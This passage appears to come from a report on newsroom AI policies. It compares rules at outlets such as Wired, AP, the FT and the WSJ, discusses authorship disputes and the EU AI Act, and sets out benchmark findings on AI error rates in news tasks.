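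Some provisions appeared in only one or two policies. *The Guardian* committed to fair payment for people whose work goes into AI models, and to guarding against bias in the models and their training data. The *Financial Times* kept an internal register of its uses of AI, which would let editors find every article made with a tool that turned out to be faulty. *Der Spiegel* also documented its uses, partly to exchange information with other media.

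Kaffee and colleagues studied only European outlets that publish their rules. Their categories record whether a policy covers a subject, not how demanding it is. A broader 2025 analysis by De-Lima-Santos and colleagues covered newsroom guidelines in 17 countries. According to Reisjå and Løvlie, it found that almost all of the guidelines strongly required people to always supervise the technology. Both studies found this requirement, which is about as close to a universal rule as the field has.

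A newsroom can require human supervision and still use AI heavily. *VG* required human approval but also had what Reisjå and Løvlie call an "AI-first policy", which told journalists with a new idea to try it out on an AI tool first and only then take it to a colleague. During the 2025 election, a record 60 per cent of its journalists were using AI at the same time, and management was aiming for 80 per cent.

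### Opinion writers and other contributors

Staff rules do not necessarily bind outsiders, who write most op-eds. In August 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* allowed its opinion writers to use AI in their writing without disclosing it, according to *Top WSJ Editor Approves AI-Assisted Writing* (Dupré, 2026). A senior editor called AI a "fact of modern life". The issue had come up because the investor Stanley Druckenmiller admitted using AI for a *Journal* op-ed after a reporter from the news site NOTUS asked whether a chatbot had written one of its lines.

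Some other newspapers took the opposite view. Nieman Lab contacted 24 American newspapers, and no editor who replied would accept an AI-written op-ed, according to *Newspaper opinion editors push back on AI-written op-eds after WSJ defense* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). Editors with more relaxed practices had less reason to reply, which may partly explain the unanimity.

The *Financial Times* applies its strict AI rules to contributors. It added a note to an article by a professor at Harvard's Kennedy School because he had used AI to condense his own work. Tofel (2026), in *Time for Some Ground Rules for AI and Writing*, doubts that such a rule makes sense, and asks how what the professor did differs from accepting the changes that Microsoft Word suggests. One answer is that a model condensing a passage chooses what to leave out and can change the meaning by dropping a qualification, although someone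 who wrote the original is unusually well placed to notice.

The table below summarises these policies. The entries for the five European outlets come from Kaffee and colleagues, and those for AP in 2026 from MediaPost. A dash means the source records no rule on that point.

| Outlet and version | Who checks | What they must check | Limits on AI | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Wired*, March 2023 | An editor | Accuracy of AI-suggested headlines | No AI-written or AI-edited text, images or video | Undisclosed AI text treated like plagiarism |
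| AP, August 2023 | AP journalists | All output, as "unvetted source material" | No publishable content, no changes to photos, video or audio | Label on AI images that are the subject of a story |
| AP, July 2026 | A journalist | All output | No replacing of reporting, source verification, fact-checking or editorial judgement | – |
| *The Guardian*, 2025 or earlier | A person | Warning about errors | – | Required |
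| BBC, 2025 or earlier | A person | "Accuracy and reliability" | AI as a supporting tool only | Required |
| *Financial Times*, 2025 or earlier | A person | Warning about errors | No AI-written articles or photorealistic images | Required, plus internal register |
| *Der Spiegel*, 2025 or earlier | Editorial approval | Warning about errors | Articles and images allowed under supervision | Required, plus internal record |
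| ANP, 2025 or earlier | Editorial approval | Warning about errors | Articles and images allowed under supervision | – |
| *Wall Street Journal* opinion pages, August 2026 | – | – | Authors may write with AI | Not required |

### How much checking the rules require

AP's 2026 rule, as MediaPost reports it, requires only review by a journalist, the least demanding check in these policies. If a rule requires only that, or only "human oversight", an editor has no grounds to object when someone just skims an AI summary.

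Approval by an editor, as at *Der Spiegel* and ANP, gives a named person the power to refuse publication and responsibility for the result. It does not in itself add fact-checking, and may even reduce it if the journalist and the editor each rely on the other to do it.

WTWH, a publisher of trade magazines, has a much stricter rule. Under its *AI Policy Statement*, journalists may use information from AI only if they have verified it, and they "should always be able to cite the original source". This is close to a fact-check in the strict sense, and an editor can test compliance by asking for the source. WTWH otherwise allows AI quite freely, for outlines, interview questions and suggested headlines, but it does not publish AI text verbatim in its journalism.

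Outright bans on AI text are common among magazines and specialist sites. The science magazine Undark does not accept or publish editorial text that AI has generated or line-edited, and its *Artificial Intelligence Policy* applies the same rule to pitches and drafts. The entertainment site The A.V. Club calls AI authorship "strictly forbidden" in a September 2026 version of its *AI Policy*, but lets staff use spelling and grammar checkers. The *AI Policy* of The Open Notebook, a site for science journalists, is stricter than both and rules out AI-generated headlines, translations and summaries, the three uses that AP allowed first when it relaxed its own standards.

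Physics World's *AI policy* bars the magazine from publishing "fresh content generated by AI", except to show readers what a tool can do. The magazine may use AI to transcribe and summarise interviews that its own journalists recorded, and to draft summaries of its own articles. As at AP, the editor can then check the output against the original.

A ban on AI-written text does not prevent errors from research done with AI. Undark lets contributors experiment with AI as a research aid, and some contributors to The Open Notebook use it to orient themselves in a subject. A reporter can copy a false date from a chatbot into their notes and later use it in a sentence they write themselves, without breaking any rule about who writes the text. WTWH's sourcing rule would catch this kind of error, and AP's rule that AI output is "unvetted source material" was also a better safeguard against it than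 a ban would have been.

### How newsrooms draft their policies

Newsrooms usually draw on existing guidance when they write AI rules. Columbia Journalism Review's *How to Develop AI Guidelines*, a July 2026 guide by Emily Goligoski, reports that several of her interviewees had relied on a starter kit from Poynter. Others had used material from AP, the Society of Professional Journalists or the American Journalism Project, which funds local news.

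Goligoski's main adviser was Anika Collier Navaroli, a former Twitter and Twitch policy specialist who now directs a journalism ethics centre at Columbia. Navaroli recommends that a newsroom decide what AI use means for it before drafting a policy, starting with its values and then considering how its staff might use AI or already do. Everyone Goligoski spoke to thought a written policy also needed training and some form of oversight. The *Wall Street Journal*'s head of newsroom AI and data wanted to "lead with excitement rather than fear", while the standards editor of Australia's public broadcaster, the ABC, was more concerned that policies match what audiences expect and work in practice.

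Poynter's internal template is more specific about checking than most finished policies. *Template for a basic newsroom generative AI policy* (McBride, Mahadevan and Elkins, last updated in August 2024) requires humans to verify all information that AI generates. A journalist may use a language model for research but must "independently verify every fact". Asking another AI tool is not enough, and facts must be checked against several authoritative sources that people have created, edited or curated.

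Before using AI, staff fill in a form stating the journalistic purpose, the risks, the journalists responsible and the editors in charge. They must also answer the question "How will you fact-check the results?", so they will at least find out in advance if there is no good way to do it. The form also requires an editor to review the prompts and says that "everything should be replicable". This is hard to achieve with a language model, which can give different answers to the same prompt. Keeping a copy of the output would be more realistic.

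On other points, the template leaves the decision to the newsroom, so two newsrooms can adopt it and have opposite rules. The line on article summaries begins "Do [or do not] use AI", and the template offers similar choices for illustrations and social media posts.

Poynter's separate template for the policy that readers see, *Template for a public newsroom generative AI policy*, contains a weaker commitment, under which journalists "strive to verify" anything created with generative AI. It also allows chatbots to answer readers without prior review, as long as the newsroom builds in safeguards and monitors them regularly. This exception openly reflects the fact that an editor cannot approve each answer when a chatbot replies immediately. It also means that a newsroom can promise human responsibility for everything it publishes and still publish text that nobody there has read.

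Some outlets adopt template policies almost word for word, as the religion site FāVS News did with Poynter's public template. FāVS News' *AI Policy* leaves out the template's sentence on chatbots and adds fact-checking to the tasks AI may assist with. This addition does not contradict Poynter's internal template, which only rejects AI as the sole check, but the FāVS News policy does not mention that limit.

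Other newsrooms have developed more of their rules themselves. Lichfield drafted *Wired*'s policy, had senior colleagues vet it, discussed it at a full newsroom meeting and then took it to the management of Condé Nast, the magazine's owner. The staff debated whether to allow AI for editing stories, writing headlines or brainstorming. *Physics World* decided its rules after taking part in a trial of Microsoft's Copilot, which it used to summarise interviews and research papers and to draft video scripts.

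Most newsrooms that write AI rules expect to revise them. *On Controlled Change* (Dodds, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 13 editors, journalists and innovation managers in the Dutch media. It reports that newsrooms were writing "adaptive guidelines" that change with the technology, while staff experimented with tools to learn which ones they needed. The paper presents this as a way for journalists to keep their professional authority. OpenNews, a journalism support group, cites The Narwhal, a Canadian outlet whose AI working group "will regularly evaluate and update" its standards. OpenNews also advises newsrooms that avoid AI entirely to publish a statement saying so.

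Reisjå and Løvlie cite Dodds and others, who note that constant rule changes leave journalists unsure what they may do. An AP reporter who learned the rules in 2023 and missed the later updates would now be wrong about translations, summaries and headlines.

In 2026, newsrooms were still revising their answers to the ethical questions raised by AI. Three years earlier, Scott Brodbeck, who runs a group of local news sites around Arlington, Virginia, had expected some of those questions to "fall away" as the novelty wore off. He thought the profession was worrying about the wrong thing, and told Poynter that newsrooms should first ask whether AI made anything better for readers. His sites were already using it to summarise press releases and write social media posts.

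### Were the rules a response to CNET?

These policies came soon after the CNET corrections and address the same danger. There is strong direct evidence that *Wired* adopted its policy in response to CNET, but little such evidence for the other organisations.

Lichfield told Nieman Lab that journalists had been discussing how to use generative AI since ChatGPT's release, and that the news about CNET was "the accelerant" for *Wired*'s policy. Goudarzi, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, also reports that the errors at CNET prompted Lichfield to act. The policy fits that account. *Wired* based its ban on the tools' errors, bias and dull prose and on the risk of plagiarism, and two of these problems, arguably three, had just occurred at CNET.

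AP's standards have a different history. AP began work on them before it signed its licensing deal with OpenAI, and they mention ChatGPT by name. Barrett compared the moment to the rise of the internet when she explained the standards to Poynter. Poynter had urged newsrooms that spring to write standards because it saw a "transformational moment" in journalism. Kaffee and colleagues similarly attribute organisations' AI guidelines to the technology's rapid spread, and Dodds and colleagues trace the alarm inside news organisations to ChatGPT and other language models.

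Many smaller outlets seem to have taken their rules from others. The policy at CityBeat, a Cincinnati weekly, includes the sentence "We do not publish stories with text generated by AI", which is *Wired*'s with only the subject of the sentence changed. The policy also shares *Wired*'s ban on snippets and its complaint that AI writing is dull and unoriginal. Undark's policy has some of the same features, including the ban on boilerplate explanations and newsletter copy and the exemption for marketing emails. If these outlets borrowed from *Wired*, CNET's errors influenced them indirectly. FāVS News took its text from Poynter, and Physics World cites its own trial.

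The A.V. Club's policy refers to no outside event, and justifies its ban by the need for original reporting in the site's own voice.

In 2026 the Society of Professional Journalists revised its ethics code for the first time in 12 years. The code is a voluntary guide that many American newsrooms keep on the wall. *For a century, journalists have had a voluntary ethics code* (Noveck, 2026) gives artificial intelligence as the first reason for the revision. Chris Roberts, vice-chairman of the society's ethics committee, told Noveck that news organisations "sometimes misused" a technology that saves them money but causes trouble if they use it badly. That description fits CNET and, by 2026, many other outlets. The board endorsed the revision on 25 September and the members then approved it, according to Editor & Publisher's *SPJ overwhelmingly approves revisions to its Code of Ethics*.

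The timing of the policies doesn't show whether ChatGPT or CNET's errors prompted them, because editors who wrote policies in the summer of 2023 had heard of both. Some surely thought of CNET without mentioning it, since it was the best-known example of what could go wrong. Newsrooms would probably have written rules anyway, but CNET's errors probably led a few to write them sooner and make them stricter.

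*Wired*'s ban would have stopped CNET's 77 articles, as would AP's original standards and the requirement at the *Financial Times*, *Le Parisien* and *Süddeutsche Zeitung* that people write the articles. Properly applying Poynter's internal template would have exposed the worst errors, because nobody could have independently verified the $10,300 in interest. But a rule allowing AI to write articles with an editor's approval would not have stopped any of the articles, because CNET's editors had approved all 77.

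## Where does assistance end and generation begin?

A newsroom that bans AI-written text has to decide which uses of AI count as writing. A spell-checker changes the published text without writing the article, whereas a chatbot that drafts a whole column from a one-line request has clearly written it. The disputes concern the uses in between, such as rewording a clumsy paragraph or cutting an article from 1,500 words to 800.

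Policies distinguish assistance from generation using three tests, often without naming them: whether readers see the software's output, whether the software composed the wording, and whether it changed the meaning. The three tests give the same result for some tasks but different results for others, including several that newsrooms perform every day.

### Readers, wording and meaning

The reader test treats AI output as generative if the audience sees it. AP's original ban on using AI to create publishable content was a rule of this kind. The test is the easiest of the three to apply, because an editor only has to check whether the output was published. But taken literally, it covers every comma that a grammar checker moves. It also does not cover a fact that a reporter gets from a chatbot and rewords, since readers never see the chatbot's answer.

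The wording test depends on who composed the sentences. *Wired*'s ban on AI text rests on it, and so does the *Los Angeles Times* rule for outside contributors, which, Abu-Fadel reports, allows AI for research but accepts no generated text. But composing is a matter of degree. A writer can accept one synonym from the software, then a better verb, then a tidier version of the whole sentence, and no single step makes the text the machine's. Some outlets therefore set the limit very low. *USA Today* accepts only basic spelling and grammar checks. *The Washington Post* is stricter still, at least on paper, with a requirement for guest writers that few people who use a modern word processor could truthfully meet. *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that they must confirm a submission was "not created or manipulated with artificial intelligence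 or editing software".

Under the meaning test, software may change how a text reads but not what it claims. Yu, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom*, found this view among 16 media professionals they interviewed in Germany, China and Malaysia. The interviewees were mostly willing to let AI handle language, length, format and tone, but wanted to keep control of factual claims, interpretation and stance. One editor at a commercial outlet objected to any adaptation that might reverse an argument.

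The same interviews show why the distinction is hard to maintain. A producer at a German public broadcaster compared two sentences about shopkeepers. "They opened their shops again" is neutral, but "they could open their shops again" suggests that something, perhaps an attack, had been stopping them. The word "could," added by the software, looks like a change of style, but only someone who knows what happened to the shops can tell whether it matters.

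### Seven tasks under the three tests

The table below applies the tests to seven common tasks. The entries assume that the software works as intended, and they do not come from any newsroom's policy.

| Task | Do readers see the output? | Did AI compose the wording? | Did AI change the meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribing an interview | Assistive, unless readers get the transcript or captions | Assistive | Assistive |
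| Proofreading | Generative, if taken literally | Assistive, until the software rephrases | Assistive |
| Translating an article | Generative | Generative | Assistive |
| Condensing a writer's draft | Generative | Usually generative | Depends on what the software leaves out |
| Suggesting headlines | Generative, if an editor uses one | Generative | Depends on what the headline stresses |
| Summarising the outlet's own article | Generative | Generative | Depends on what the software leaves out |
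| Writing a first draft from notes | Generative | Generative | Usually generative |

Transcription is easy to classify as assistance, and writing a first draft as generation. A transcript contains the speaker's words, and normally only the reporter reads it. When software writes a first draft from notes, it chooses the opening, orders the facts and connects them. Even if every fact comes from the reporter, the software may add a causal claim that the reporter didn't make. Some outlets openly accept this tradeoff. One is Cleveland.com, where reporting and writing have become separate jobs, according to the title of CJR's *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026).

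The tests disagree most about translation. Software writes every word of a translated article and readers see all of it, but the facts and the argument should be those of the original. The meaning test is therefore the most lenient about translation, as it is about headlines and summaries. AP chose these three tasks when it first relaxed its ban on publishable AI content. In effect, it moved from the reader test towards the meaning test and asked an editor to make sure that the meaning stayed the same. The Open Notebook, which forbids all three, kept to the wording test.

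Proofreading seems harmless, but few people use a chatbot only to proofread. When asked to check a paragraph, it will often return a smoother one. Kaffee and colleagues, in their comparison of ten European policies, put spelling checks, proofreading and rephrasing into a single category, "language tool". That describes the software fairly, but it doesn't show where writers stop correcting their own sentences and start adopting ones they didn't write.

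Condensing a text is probably the hardest case. If software only deletes sentences, the remaining words are still the author's. But a language model asked to shorten a text has to select what to drop, and it usually rewords the rest.

Yu and colleagues measured how much essential information language models lost when adapting 12 news articles, each for five kinds of audience. For each article, a researcher listed two to four pieces of essential information, including qualifications and context as well as the central claims, and a journalist checked the list. The adaptations kept only about 75 per cent of these pieces, though none of the losses was judged to alter the main idea. Explicitly instructing the models to preserve the meaning raised the share kept by about five percentage points on average.

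The information lost also differed by audience. Yu and colleagues compared the versions that Google's Gemini wrote for intermediate language learners with those it wrote for specialists. On average, about a third of the essential pieces found in either version appeared in only one. Suppose one version of a report on a drug trial omits the size of the trial and the other omits the side effects. Both are accurate, but their readers learn different things about the drug.

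Human editors also drop facts when they shorten a story, so omitting some is not in itself a failing. But the assurance that "the software only changed the length" is weaker than it sounds. One interviewee described producing ten short versions of a master article and checking them for factual accuracy, which is sensible but would not reveal a missing qualification.

### Crikey and Marie Claire Australia

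In 2026 several outlets had to apply these distinctions in public, in disputes over who had written an article rather than whether it was true.

In March the Australian news site Crikey removed four articles by Jo Tarnawsky, a former chief of staff to Australia's deputy prime minister. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that this followed a LinkedIn complaint by Toby Walsh, a professor of AI, that AI had written much of the latest article, which was about "using ethical influence to create change". Tarnawsky denied this and told Crikey that she had used ChatGPT to sense-check and proofread the text, to suggest subheadings and, in some cases, to "ask for better phrasings".

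By her account, most of this was assistive under the wording test, except the phrasings and subheadings. Crikey did not need to decide between her account and Walsh's because its editor-in-chief, Sophie Black, wrote that the site's guidelines "prohibit the use of AI", and a total ban applies whatever the purpose. Black also admitted that Crikey had not sent Tarnawsky the guidelines before she submitted the article.

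*The Saturday Paper* had published an article by the same author in February. It left the piece online and added a note that she had made limited use of ChatGPT "for research and as a thesaurus", and that the publisher, Schwartz Media, does not allow AI to produce its journalism. The paper apparently did not count such limited use as producing journalism, but still thought readers should know about it.

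Four months later, *Marie Claire Australia* published an article about a film of *The Odyssey* with part of a chatbot's reply left in the text. The passage began, "This version feels a little tighter and more magazine-style," and went on to explain why "embracing his villain era" was the better phrase. Tobitt reports that the magazine's publisher, Are Media, told Crikey that the reporter had used AI to refine the wording, that company policy allowed this, and that there had been no breach. The article was nevertheless removed.

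One Australian publication treated asking AI for better phrasings as a breach, while another considered it acceptable. Outlets may reasonably have different standards of authorship, but Are Media's answer shows that following such a rule does not guarantee publishable copy. The reporter had used AI for assistance rather than generation, and readers still got a paragraph that nobody could have meant to publish.

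### The Financial Times and The Sydney Morning Herald

Ricardo Hausmann, a professor at Harvard's Kennedy School, wrote a column for the *Financial Times* in August 2026 about President Trump's tariffs. Readers complained in the comments that it sounded like AI. Mediaite's *Financial Times Slaps Disclaimer on Harvard Professor's Anti-Trump Article* reports that three days after publication, the newspaper added a note at the top saying that AI had condensed a longer draft before Hausmann submitted it, and that the newspaper's code prohibits AI "in the writing process".

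That phrase is broader than the code's wording in the passage Tobitt quotes. Under that passage, the default is that nobody may use generative AI to write all or part of an article, or to create anything else that readers see, unless exceptional circumstances justify it and the use is approved. The code therefore combines the wording test with the reader test, and Hausmann's column failed both. The AI detector Pangram classed the column as 79 per cent AI, a mixture of human and machine text, which is roughly what one would expect if a model had rewritten the draft while shortening it.

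The meaning test gives him a better defence, because he had written the longer draft himself and nobody has shown that the shorter one misstated his view. The *Financial Times* seems to have given that some weight, since it flagged the column rather than removing it.

*The Sydney Morning Herald* had been less forgiving in June, when it removed an opinion piece that urged students not to "outsource your thinking". The writer, Cath Ellis, is a professor at Western Sydney University whose job includes academic integrity. According to Information Age's *Academic defends AI-written article*, she had the idea on public transport, put 40,000 words of her own earlier material into Microsoft's Copilot, and had it give her thoughts a coherent structure. The early drafts were based on Copilot's summary of that material.

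Ellis insisted that the article was written "with" AI and not "by" it, and that there was "a really big difference". Her university agreed and called the use sophisticated and appropriate. The distinction has some merit, because using a model to work from 40,000 words of an expert's own writing differs from having it answer a stranger's prompt, and the views in the piece were presumably hers.

But an op-ed has room for only a small part of 40,000 words, so the model's summary helped determine which of her points Ellis would make, and choosing those points is a large part of writing an opinion column. Ellis also said the method spared her from "writing sentences from scratch", so by her own account the article fails the wording test. The newspaper's owner, Nine, lets writers use AI for research and ideas but not to write stories, and it promises to label any AI-generated material it publishes.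 Ellis's article carried no label, and the *Herald*'s editor said nobody had told the paper about the use of AI. Ellis said she would not have submitted the article if she had known the policy.

### The Wall Street Journal's defence

The *Wall Street Journal* reached the opposite conclusion about a text with at least as much AI in it. On 24 August 2026 it published an op-ed in which the investor Stanley Druckenmiller criticised his former colleague, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, for intervening in the bond market. A Pangram test classed the whole text as AI. In NOTUS's *Billionaire Stanley Druckenmiller's WSJ Op-Ed Criticizing Bessent Was Written With AI*, Druckenmiller said that he had of course used AI, as he does for everything he writes, but denied that it had written "the whole thing" and said he had rejected many of its suggestions.

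Paul Gigot, who edits the *Journal*'s editorial page, defended the piece with an unusually clear statement of the meaning test. He judged a contribution by whether it "reflects an author's original argument" and whether the author has the standing to make it. He added that the paper had known Druckenmiller for years and that nobody could doubt the opinion was his own.

Gigot does not apply that test to his own staff. *Much ado about artificial intelligence* (Roush, 2026) reproduces part of a later column in which he wrote that everything the opinion staff write must be original, with "no letting AI draft a column or editorial". He argued that outside contributors are a harder case because they are not professional writers and many already employ speechwriters. "How different is that from using AI to streamline an essay?" he asked. The *Journal*'s newsroom has its own separate standards, according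 to *Wall Street Journal defends billionaire's use of AI to write op-ed* (Nover, 2026). One newspaper has at least two definitions of acceptable assistance, depending on who is writing.

The comparison with speechwriters is a good one. Helen Jung, an opinion editor at *The Oregonian*, told Nieman Lab that news organisations already print op-eds that communications staff have written or heavily edited for executives and officials. She thought it would be hard to forbid ordinary contributors to polish their prose with AI, though she would not let them use it to generate the argument or the draft. In the headline of *AI commentaries are an abomination*, Kennedy (2026) also asks whether they are really any worse than ghostwritten ones.

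Ghostwriting and AI drafting differ in at least one respect that matters to an editor: a ghostwriter can say where a figure came from, and a press officer who invents one may lose their job. The comparison does show that famous contributors didn't always write every word themselves, but it doesn't justify keeping the use of AI from readers. If the two practices are alike, that is just as good a reason to disclose both. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a co-author of its policy templates, told Nover that the *Journal* should at least have disclosed the use of AI.

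Gigot's test also depends on knowing the author. An editor can vouch for Druckenmiller's opinion of the bond market because Druckenmiller has held and acted on such opinions for decades. A retired teacher who sends in a polished op-ed about school funding has no such record, and would have a harder time proving under the same test that the argument was their own. Drezner (2026), in *The Professor and the Plutocrat and AI*, compares Hausmann's case with Druckenmiller's as an instance of "unequal terrain". Only Hausmann, the professor, got the disclaimer, although according to published accounts he had started from a complete draft.

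Such cases were still a small minority on the most prominent opinion pages. Albergotti ran a month of guest articles from the *Journal*, *The Washington Post* and *The New York Times* through Pangram. Of 310 articles, the detector labelled ten as at least 80 per cent AI and another 40 as partly AI. One of the ten, by Dartmouth College provost Santiago Schnell, scored 100 per cent. Schnell said the essay came from his own thinking and that he had used ChatGPT to refine a few arguments and check the grammar. He also noted evidence that detectors are biased against non-native English speakers like him. The detector may have been wrong. ChatGPT may also have changed far more of the wording than he realised, in which case his account would accurately describe what he intended but understate how much of the text was generated.

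### Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act also distinguishes assistance from generation. Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable form so that others can detect it as artificial. The duty does not apply to the extent that a system performs "an assistive function for standard editing" or does not substantially alter the user's input or its meaning. As adopted in 2024, the Act set 2 August 2026 as the date Article 50 would start to apply.

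Like the newsroom tests, the exemption has one part about the task ("standard editing") and one about meaning ("semantics"). It surely covers correcting spelling and surely does not cover drafting an article from a one-line prompt. Cases in between are harder to settle because the Act does not define standard editing. A good translation replaces every word of the input but keeps the meaning, so whether it qualifies under the second part depends on whether a system must avoid altering both the input and its meaning, or only one of them. The more natural reading is both, which puts translation outside that part of the exemption. A model that condenses a column to half its length has certainly altered the input. An editor could argue that this is standard editing, since newspapers have always cut copy to fit, but could also argue that it is not.

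The clause would not have settled any of the disputes above, even in Europe. It binds the company that supplies the AI system, not the columnist who uses it or the newspaper that prints the column, and the mark it requires need not be visible to readers. Article 50(4) covers disclosure of AI text to the public, but exempts text that a person has reviewed and for which someone holds editorial responsibility. The phrase "to the extent" in Article 50(2) is still useful to newsrooms, because it ties the exemption to what the software did on a given occasion rather than to the product. The same chatbot can proofread one paragraph and write the next, so a policy that approves or forbids tools by name will misclassify one of those uses.

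### Authorship and responsibility

The main argument for separating assistance from generation is that it keeps clear who wrote an article and who must answer for it. A writer may approve a finished sentence without asking why it claims what it does, but composing one requires deciding what to claim, and the writer can usually explain that decision to an editor. Readers of opinion writing pay mostly for the writer's thinking, and Chris Roberts, the journalism ethicist who helps oversee the Society of Professional Journalists' code, told NOTUS that using AI "raises questions about how much time and thought" went into a piece.

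Druckenmiller replied that whoever signs a piece is responsible for it: "My name is on the piece. It's my message." He is right about accountability, since nobody else will take the blame if the argument is foolish. But CNET's editors also put their names to the finance explainers, without necessarily knowing where each claim had come from. The person who signs a piece has to answer questions about it, and is more likely to be able to do so if they also composed the text.

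Some evidence also links the distinction between assistance and generation to accuracy. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2026) found that AI-generated articles were 8.2 times more likely to contain hallucinated claims than human-written news. The comparison cannot show how much of the difference is due to the software, because an outlet that lets AI write its articles may also spend less on checking them. Editors can still use the finding to decide which drafts to read twice, even without knowing the cause.

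A line based on wording is also practical, because an editor can explain it to a contributor in one sentence. In the Crikey and *Herald* cases, one contributor had not received the rule and the other had not known about it, so neither had broken it through misunderstanding.

### Facts that nobody checks

The strongest objection to the line between assistance and generation is that it sorts uses by task, while the risk of error depends on whether the output contains unchecked facts. An AI summary of an outlet's own article is generative under the reader and wording tests, though it is easy to check against the original. Background research is assistive under nearly every policy, yet it can introduce false claims into an article written entirely by people. This happened at the technology site Ars Technica. In Aftermath's *Story About AI Being Mean Gets Pulled Because Journalist Used AI*, the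 reporter says he pasted a blog post into ChatGPT to find out why another AI tool refused to process it, and ChatGPT's paraphrase ended up in his draft as the blogger's own words.

To illustrate the research problem, Yu and colleagues asked three AI systems an open question whose answer was in a publicly available German investigation. Two failed to find the relevant figures and the third supplied wrong ones. All three answered correctly when given the investigation's address. This one case doesn't measure how often such failures occur, but it shows that the same software, on the same subject, can be reliable or unreliable depending on whether the journalist has already found the source, which no list of permitted tasks records.

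Editing can bring in new material too. In March 2026 *The New York Times* ended its relationship with the reviewer Alex Preston, who had run his own draft of a book review through an AI tool and failed to notice that it had inserted language from a *Guardian* review of the same book. *A New York Times critic used AI to write his review* observes that his apology dealt more with the copied language than with the use of AI, as if removing the overlap would have solved the problem. Removing it would not have satisfied the *Times*, which also objected to his "reliance on A.I." and so was concerned with more than risk.

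The best reply to the objection is that the line concerns authorship as well as errors. *Wired* retracted a book extract whose facts its checkers had confirmed, and readers who complained about Hausmann's column were not disputing his trade figures. People who want to read a particular economist have reason to mind if a model chose the words, even if the words are accurate. A defender of the line can also say that a rule based on risk is harder to follow than "Don't let it write", because a reporter on deadline has to judge whether a given output contains anything that needs checking.

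These replies justify the line between assistance and generation as a rule about authorship, but not as a safeguard for accuracy. An outlet that relies on it for both will check headlines closely but not research, so the two purposes need separate rules. For accuracy, AP's "unvetted source material" rule works for any task, because in effect it applies to any claim in the output that is not already in material the journalist has checked. A proofread paragraph usually contains no such claims, but a chatbot's account of a company's history nearly always does.

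Even that rule has a gap when software condenses or summarises text, because it directs attention to what the software has added. An editor who verified every claim in a summary would still miss omissions, such as the quarter of the essential information that went missing in Yu and colleagues' experiment.

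## Why do editors miss errors in AI-written text?

A rule that a person must check AI output works only if that person finds the mistakes, and CNET's editors often did not. An editor may trust the software too much, lose concentration, or assume that confident prose is accurate. The editor may also have no notes to check the draft against and too little time to look for other sources. Much of the evidence for these explanations comes from people in other occupations, so it is uncertain how strongly they apply to editors.

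### How often AI tools err on news tasks

In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions about the news, in a project run by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU). Journalists at the broadcasters assessed 2,709 answers. According to EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 45 per cent of the answers had at least one significant problem. The most common was sourcing, which was a significant problem in 31 per cent of answers. For example, some links did not support the claims attached to them. A fifth of the answers had a significant problem with accuracy, and this rate was nearly the same for all four products.

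Of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation, 12 per cent had a significant error in the quotation. The share was 20 per cent for Gemini and 4 per cent for Copilot. In an answer about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity quoted the union's leader as objecting to "drastic pay reductions", but the BBC article it cited had quoted her on "savage pay cuts". The two phrases have similar meanings, but no newspaper could print the first as a direct quotation.

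The project tested how these products answer questions from the public, not how they draft from a reporter's own material. ChatGPT ran GPT-4o and Gemini ran 2.5 Flash, which were not the strongest models of their time. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with a significant problem had fallen from 51 to 37 per cent since a test in December 2024, while the share with accuracy problems had fallen less, from 31 to 25 per cent.

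*NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) tested four newer models on 3,135 questions about politics and current events. All of them could search the web, and the results are for the versions available in May 2026.

| Model | Answers with at least one false claim | Average claims per answer | Share of claims that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 8.9% | 13.9 | 0.85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.6% | 11.5 | 3.07% |
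| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41.1% | 17.0 | 4.30% |
| Grok 4.3 | 42.9% | 19.0 | 3.62% |

An automated system classified claims as true or false, and it tended to reject some that human fact-checkers accepted. It ran partly on GPT-5.5, the top-ranked model. The ranking therefore deserves more caution than the general finding that false claims were still common. Developers have since released newer versions of the models.

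AI tools can make errors even when they are given the source documents. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, gave three tools up to 300 documents on the American legal fight over TikTok and asked them questions a reporter might ask. One of the researchers then checked the 40 answers sentence by sentence and found hallucinations in 12. The rate was 40 per cent for both ChatGPT (running GPT-5) and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 13 per cent for NotebookLM, a Google tool that links its answers to passages in the uploaded documents. The tools fabricated a few quotations, but they more often made attribution errors, such as presenting a senator's opinion at a hearing as a fact about TikTok's dangers.

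AI summaries also omit facts. Columbia Journalism Review's *I Tested How Well AI Tools Work for Journalism* compared AI and human summaries of local government meetings, using ChatGPT-4o, Claude Opus 4, Perplexity Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The short AI summaries did reasonably well. The long ones contained only about half the facts in the human versions and more hallucinations than the short ones.

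AI tools vary widely in how accurately they copy quotations. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) tested three tools on 102 scientific articles. Codex and Claude quoted word for word every time, while NotebookLM altered 7 of its 101 quotations. In *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026), only 46.9 per cent of the parents' quotes that GPT-5.4 extracted from interview transcripts matched the transcript exactly, compared with 95 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2. That test covered just ten interviews, and the prompt asked for concerns in the parents' own words without demanding exact quotation, which a reporter could easily do too.

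Journalism has no standard test for AI tools, so editors have to piece together error rates from scattered tests like these. Columbia Journalism Review's *Journalists Need Their Own Benchmark Tests for AI Tools* describes a workshop where 23 journalists tried to design a standard test. They agreed on six tasks, including summarising and fact-checking, but found that newsrooms differ too much for a single test to suit them easily, and that much of the best test material is confidential.

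### Automation bias

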